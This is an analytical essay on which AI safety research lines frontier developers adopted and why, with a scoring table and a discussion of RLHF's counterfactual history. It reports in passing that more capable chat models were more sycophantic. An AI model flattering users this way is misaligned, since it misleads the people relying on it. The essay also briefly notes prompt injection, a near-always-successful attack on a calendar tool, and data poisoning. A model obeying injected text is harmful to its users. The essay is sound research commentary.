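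Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work only on problems that scale won't fix, but developers reused research on both kinds of problem. Scores on preference benchmarks correlate closely with capability, yet preference learning was the most thoroughly reused line of research, presumably because customers want the qualities those benchmarks measure. Robustness to optimised attacks doesn't improve with capability, and developers reused adversarial training there because waiting for a better model wasn't enough. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) adds limited evidence that newer models aren't always more robust, since the third of the four generations of Google's open Gemma models it tested was the most vulnerable to attack.

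Ren's group also goes too far in treating preference alignment as barely distinct from capability. A correlation across models doesn't control for how each model was trained, and the developers of the strongest models may also do the most post-training. InstructGPT is a cleaner test because human raters preferred the less capable model's outputs. Ren's study leaves out transparency and anomaly detection because they lack established benchmarks, so it provides no evidence about saliency maps or out-of-distribution detection.

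### Goals that nobody can define

Methods that need a complete list of right answers or a natural limit on what people may type cannot be applied to a general assistant, which has neither. This is the best explanation of why learning from comparisons moved into practical use while certified defences stayed in research. A certificate requires a stated set of inputs. With comparisons, people could say which of two summaries they preferred without anyone first defining a good summary.

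Rewards from automatic checkers have become very important even though they need exact answers. Developers can meet that requirement by choosing training tasks that have exact answers, but they have no such choice over the inputs that an attacker will send.

Tolerating vague goals wasn't enough for a method to be reused either. Feature visualization needs no labels or stated goal, but language-model researchers still dropped its optimized images. A better explanation for this case and for saliency maps is that both methods made or measured small changes to pixels, and words can't change by small amounts. Researchers kept using gradient methods by applying them to activations inside the network, which are continuous.

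### Cheap additions and the hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Researchers had most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks decades before the networks worked well. Ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication these networks need, and progress came only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

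Hooker argues that one missing factor is enough to make an idea fail, which she calls the Anna Karenina principle after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Capsule networks, designed to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that everyone used. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, whose hardware favours transformers over alternatives such as text diffusion.

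Taken strictly, the hardware explanation doesn't account very well for which lines of safety research were reused, because nearly all of them ran on the same chips and used the same gradients. The exceptions are methods that average over every state of a small world. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop algorithms for future hardware, but with new chips they would still have to decide which inputs a certified defence should cover.

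Developers seem to prefer methods that fit into their existing pipelines. Linear probes add almost no computation, and fine-tuning InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3, whereas randomized smoothing needed 100,000 runs of the classifier to certify each image.

But the simplest out-of-distribution detector also needs almost no extra compute, and no frontier developer is known to use it. Developers did reuse adversarial training, which was among the most compute-intensive methods, though they reduced the compute it needed by adding new attacks in rounds instead of at every step. The compute a method required seems to have affected how developers adapted it more than whether they reused it.

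### Researchers inside the companies

Much of the knowledge needed to make a method work never gets into a paper, so a company that employs the inventors has a head start. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons and the InstructGPT paper. Olah worked on feature visualization at Google and on sparse autoencoders at Anthropic.

However, *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight authors, all at DeepMind, and the group that trained networks with interval bounds also worked there. Neither line of research appears in public accounts of how frontier models are made. Linear probes came from a university group in Montreal, yet both Anthropic and Google have used them. Company researchers contributed to nearly every line of research, so their involvement can't explain why only some were reused.

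It may still explain why some ideas were reused sooner than others. Comparisons were first used on Atari games and reached a commercial language model about five years later, while probes took about nine years to go from image classifiers to tests on Anthropic's production traffic. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and language models worth monitoring didn't exist for most of those nine years.

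### A threat that costs money

In his talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a photograph of a cat that a classifier had labelled as guacamole, and said this was no real threat because nobody would try to cause such an error in practice. Companies had little reason to pay for a defence until models began to read emails from strangers and act on them. Google and OpenAI use adversarial training to defend against prompt injection, and the two companies with documented probes use them to detect dangerous misuse.

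Certified defences address the same attackers, though, and developers didn't adopt them. No developer is known to use an impact penalty either, even though side effects are now a commercial problem too, as the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. A threat creates demand for a solution but doesn't determine which one developers choose, and in the case of side effects the demand is also very recent.

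### Scoring the research lines

The scores in the table describe each method roughly as it stood in 2020, except in the columns on products and threats, which reflect later events. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

| Research line | Better product | Grows with scale | Tolerates vague goals | Cheap to add | Authors in companies | Commercial threat | Use by frontier developers |
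|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Stated |
| Adversarial training | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Stated |
| Adaptive testing | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stated |
| Linear probes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Stated |
| Calibration | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Measurement only |
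| Saliency maps | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Related gradient method tested |
| Feature visualization | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Pictures replaced |
| Certified defences | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No public evidence |
| Out-of-distribution detection | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No public evidence |
| Impact penalties and constraints | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No public evidence |
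| Safe interruption | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No public evidence |

Two explanations hold up reasonably well. The first is commercial threat, which accounts for three of the four lines of research with stated use in frontier models. The second is not needing exact definitions, since no line that needs them has stated use. Better products and growth with scale each account only for learning from comparisons, so both explanations depend on a single case. Company authorship and low cost hardly distinguish the lines.

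The most defensible explanation is that developers reused a method if it improved the product or addressed a threat that worried them, and if it still worked without exact definitions of inputs and goals. This fits ten of the eleven lines of research. The exception is impact penalties, which meet the first condition and partly meet the second, but which developers have not adopted. If developers adopt them in the next few years, this explanation will be more convincing.

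### How little eleven cases can show

If a "Yes" counts as a prediction of stated use and anything else as a prediction against it, four of the six explanations each match eight of the eleven outcomes. Predicting "no" every time would match seven. Filling in the six columns by coin toss would produce at least one column with eight or more matches about half the time. The combined account does better, but it is easy to build a rule that fits once the outcomes are known.

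The explanations also overlap. Learning from comparisons has nearly all the proposed advantages, so we can't tell from its reuse which ones mattered. Adversarial training, adaptive testing and certified defences aren't independent cases, because they share researchers and address the same problem.

The last column records what companies disclose. If a developer were using temperature scaling to correct its models' confidence without disclosing it, the calibration row would have to change, and so would the claim that exact definitions prevented reuse.

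The choice of cases may also be skewed. Ren's group observes that work by well-known safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default. If so, a list of successful safety ideas will include some that companies would have wanted even if nobody had called them safety research.

### Would someone else have built RLHF?

RLHF may have been close to inevitable, since the comparison formula and the first systems that learned from preferences were already years old by 2017. Lambert and colleagues describe RLHF as the culmination of several fields, and trace parts of its mathematics to work on optimal control from around 1960. Once language models were good enough to sell, every company building one had a reason to make it follow instructions. On this view, the early researchers mainly made RLHF arrive sooner.

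Cruder methods, however, might have taken the place of RLHF. A company could have trained its model only to imitate good answers, and many companies apparently thought that would be enough. Training on human feedback beat imitation in the summarization experiments, but the researchers didn't test imitation after spending as much on better examples as they spent on feedback. If imitation would have done nearly as well with that money, RLHF was easier to replace than its success suggests.

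There is no way to check what would have happened without the 2017 paper. Every later developer could read it, so the spread of RLHF between companies isn't a series of independent discoveries. Hooker acknowledges that it is similarly hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Whether RLHF was inevitable affects the six explanations. If it was, developers adopted it because it was useful, and its inventors' jobs mattered little. If it wasn't, a few people's choice of project may have shaped how developers train models, and a table of general causes would leave that out. The answer also affects how much credit or blame the early researchers deserve. Making models more useful presumably attracted investment and sped up AI development, which some people in AI safety regard as a harm. Anyone who says that others would have built RLHF soon afterwards has to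 discount both the harm and the benefit.

Some form of learning from feedback would probably have arrived within a few years. It is much less certain that it would have come with a separate reward model, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and published experiments on how the reward fails.

### What the dropped work was good for

Adaptive testing, which Google applied to Gemini, is one of the clearest examples of successful reuse. The practice developed from defences that failed, and it could be reused without them.

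In his talk, Carlini also warns more broadly about extrapolation. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had been rising in roughly a straight line. If that trend had continued, it would have reached about 90 per cent by the time he spoke, but it levelled off. Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope with the vaguer ones that language models present.

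Still, a warning like this may not have needed more than nine thousand papers. Most of its value probably came from the first few hundred and the small number that re-tested the others.

The work also trained people. Carlini broke image defences before he joined Anthropic, and he very likely brought his habits with him. But no study compares such researchers with equally able people who spent the same years on something else, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

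Abandoned ideas can also become useful later. Hooker points out that Charles Babbage worked out the stored program and conditional branching in the nineteenth century, and that engineers had to rediscover them a century later, when they had the tools to make them work. Certified defences might likewise be useful in the parts of a model that process images.

### Adopted and effective are different things

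When a company adopts a method, somebody there thought it was worth using, but it may not have made the company's models safer. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, which wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Among the models Ren's group tested, more capable chat models were more sycophantic, and calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in models without chat training. Google used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5, but the best attack on the calendar tool still nearly always worked.

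A method that improves safety on average can also do so unevenly. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed, found that reinforcement learning for safety helped much more in some categories of harm than in others, with the largest gains in expert advice and disinformation.

Effective methods can equally go unused. Randomized smoothing does what its theorem promises, for images and within its radius.

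To show that a method makes a model safer, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, then have informed attackers try to break both. Researchers rarely do this with frontier models, partly because of the cost. Rando and colleagues note that a single training run can cost millions of dollars, which already rules out controlled experiments on poisoned training data. Safeguards added after training are easier to test because a developer can switch them off.

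Even a good result in such an experiment would not show whether total harm rises or falls. If a safeguard halves failures from 2 to 1 in every 10,000 tasks, and customers respond by giving the model three times as many tasks, total failures rise by half. More capable models also contain more knowledge that could be misused. In Ren's data, the correlation between general capability and safety on a test of hazardous biological knowledge was −87.5 per cent, so a safeguard that blocks the same share of attacks may be guarding more dangerous knowledge with each new model.
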